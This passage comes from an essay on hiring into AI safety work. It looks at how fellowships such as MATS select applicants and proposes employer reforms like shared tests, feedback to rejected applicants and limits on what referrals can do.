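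However, only about 8% of applicants passed the mentors' bar in that round. If a fellowship admitted the top 8% on scores that correlate at 0.4 with how well people would do, it would reject about three-quarters of the applicants who would have been in the top 8% for performance. Any selection process with so few places would make many such mistakes. But an employer that considers only former fellows repeats all of them, even if the rejected applicants do well later.

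Selection also seems to be starting earlier. Some advisers now tell newcomers to do a BlueDot course, the ARENA training programme or a part-time SPAR project before trying for MATS. Each step is reasonable and can teach useful skills, but together they may take a year. BlueDot claims that employers see its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, though it has an interest in people believing this. Taking the course is at least a much easier way to show motivation than spending several months in Berkeley.

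Experienced professionals may benefit least from this route, since many fellowships teach research skills to people early in their careers. After six months of volunteering for AI safety organizations and treating paid work as a side project, Marais, a web designer, had some promising leads but no contract. A commenter suspected that this system selects people who can endure months of uncertainty rather than those with the most to contribute. Seven of Linnik and Ismaili's 18 career changers reached a point where continuing seemed unsustainable.

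Placement data can't settle whether fellowships widen the network. They show that some fellows go on to a second fellowship, perhaps because the first wasn't enough to get a job, but they don't show what would have happened to any fellow without one. To measure a fellowship's effect, a programme would have to follow both the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. If the two groups were equally likely to be working in AI safety three years later, the programme would mostly be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway. If only the accepted applicants found jobs, the fellowship could be either training them well or giving them a credential that employers insist on.

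### What employers could change

People in the field have proposed several remedies:

| Remedy | Cost | Effect on speed | Whom it opens the field to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mentor evaluations | Perhaps an hour per fellow | Faster checks by later employers | Fellows whose mentors lack famous names |
| Shared pool of tested candidates | Low, but candidates must consent | Much faster for the next vacancy | Strong applicants who narrowly missed a job |
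| Joint recruitment | High at first, then lower per employer | Slow to set up | Anyone, if the employers advertise widely |
| Feedback to applicants | Low if grouped by stage | None for the current vacancy | People without friends who can explain a rejection |
| Referrals that earn only a first look | Almost none | Slower than hiring a friend directly | People without contacts, after the first stage |
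| Short paid projects | Pay for the work | Quick to start | People who can take temporary work |

Joint recruitment would save applicants the most time. If the same 500 people applied to five organizations that each set a four-hour test, they would spend 10,000 hours on tests. A shared test would cut this to 2,000. One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme in which graduates from any field took a single assessment that every federal agency recognized. Those who passed could spend two paid years finding out whether they suited government work.

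If five employers share one test, a candidate who has a bad day can lose their chance at all five. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing each of five independent tests has an 83% chance of passing at least one, but only a 30% chance of passing a single shared test. A shared pool has the same problem if employers can see low scores as well as high ones. Employers could reduce the problem by using two different tests, letting people retake them, and sharing only results that help the candidate.

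Organizations can reduce the time people spend applying without cooperating with each other. *On failing to get EA jobs* recommends short early stages, with longer tasks only for those who advance. If 500 people did a half-hour exercise and the best 100 then did another three and a half hours of work, they would spend 600 hours in total, compared with 2,000 if everyone did the full four hours. A half-hour exercise is less accurate, so the employer should use it only to remove clearly unsuitable candidates.

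Employers seem to neglect feedback to rejected applicants, given how little work it can take. One organization has tried sending them the common reasons for rejection at their stage, which avoids writing hundreds of individual letters. This can't tell applicants exactly what they did wrong, but it might show them whether most people rejected at that stage lacked a skill or just faced too much competition. Employers could also use feedback from applicants. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees held back criticism because the organization also served as a reference, so an outside body would probably have to collect the comments and pass them on anonymously.

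A commenter on Marais's post suggested that short paid projects suit work such as writing a communications strategy or reviewing a hiring process. They give the employer a finished product and the worker something to show the next employer. A project may take a month, compared with an evening for a work test, so people with full-time jobs will find it harder to accept.

Limiting what a referral can do would be the easiest change, and an employer could make it immediately. A referral would guarantee a careful reading and, if the application is plausible, an invitation to the work test. After that, the candidate would face the same anonymous grading as everyone else. The employer should add test places for referred candidates. Otherwise, if the test has 50 places and 20 go to referrals, everyone else competes for the remaining 30.
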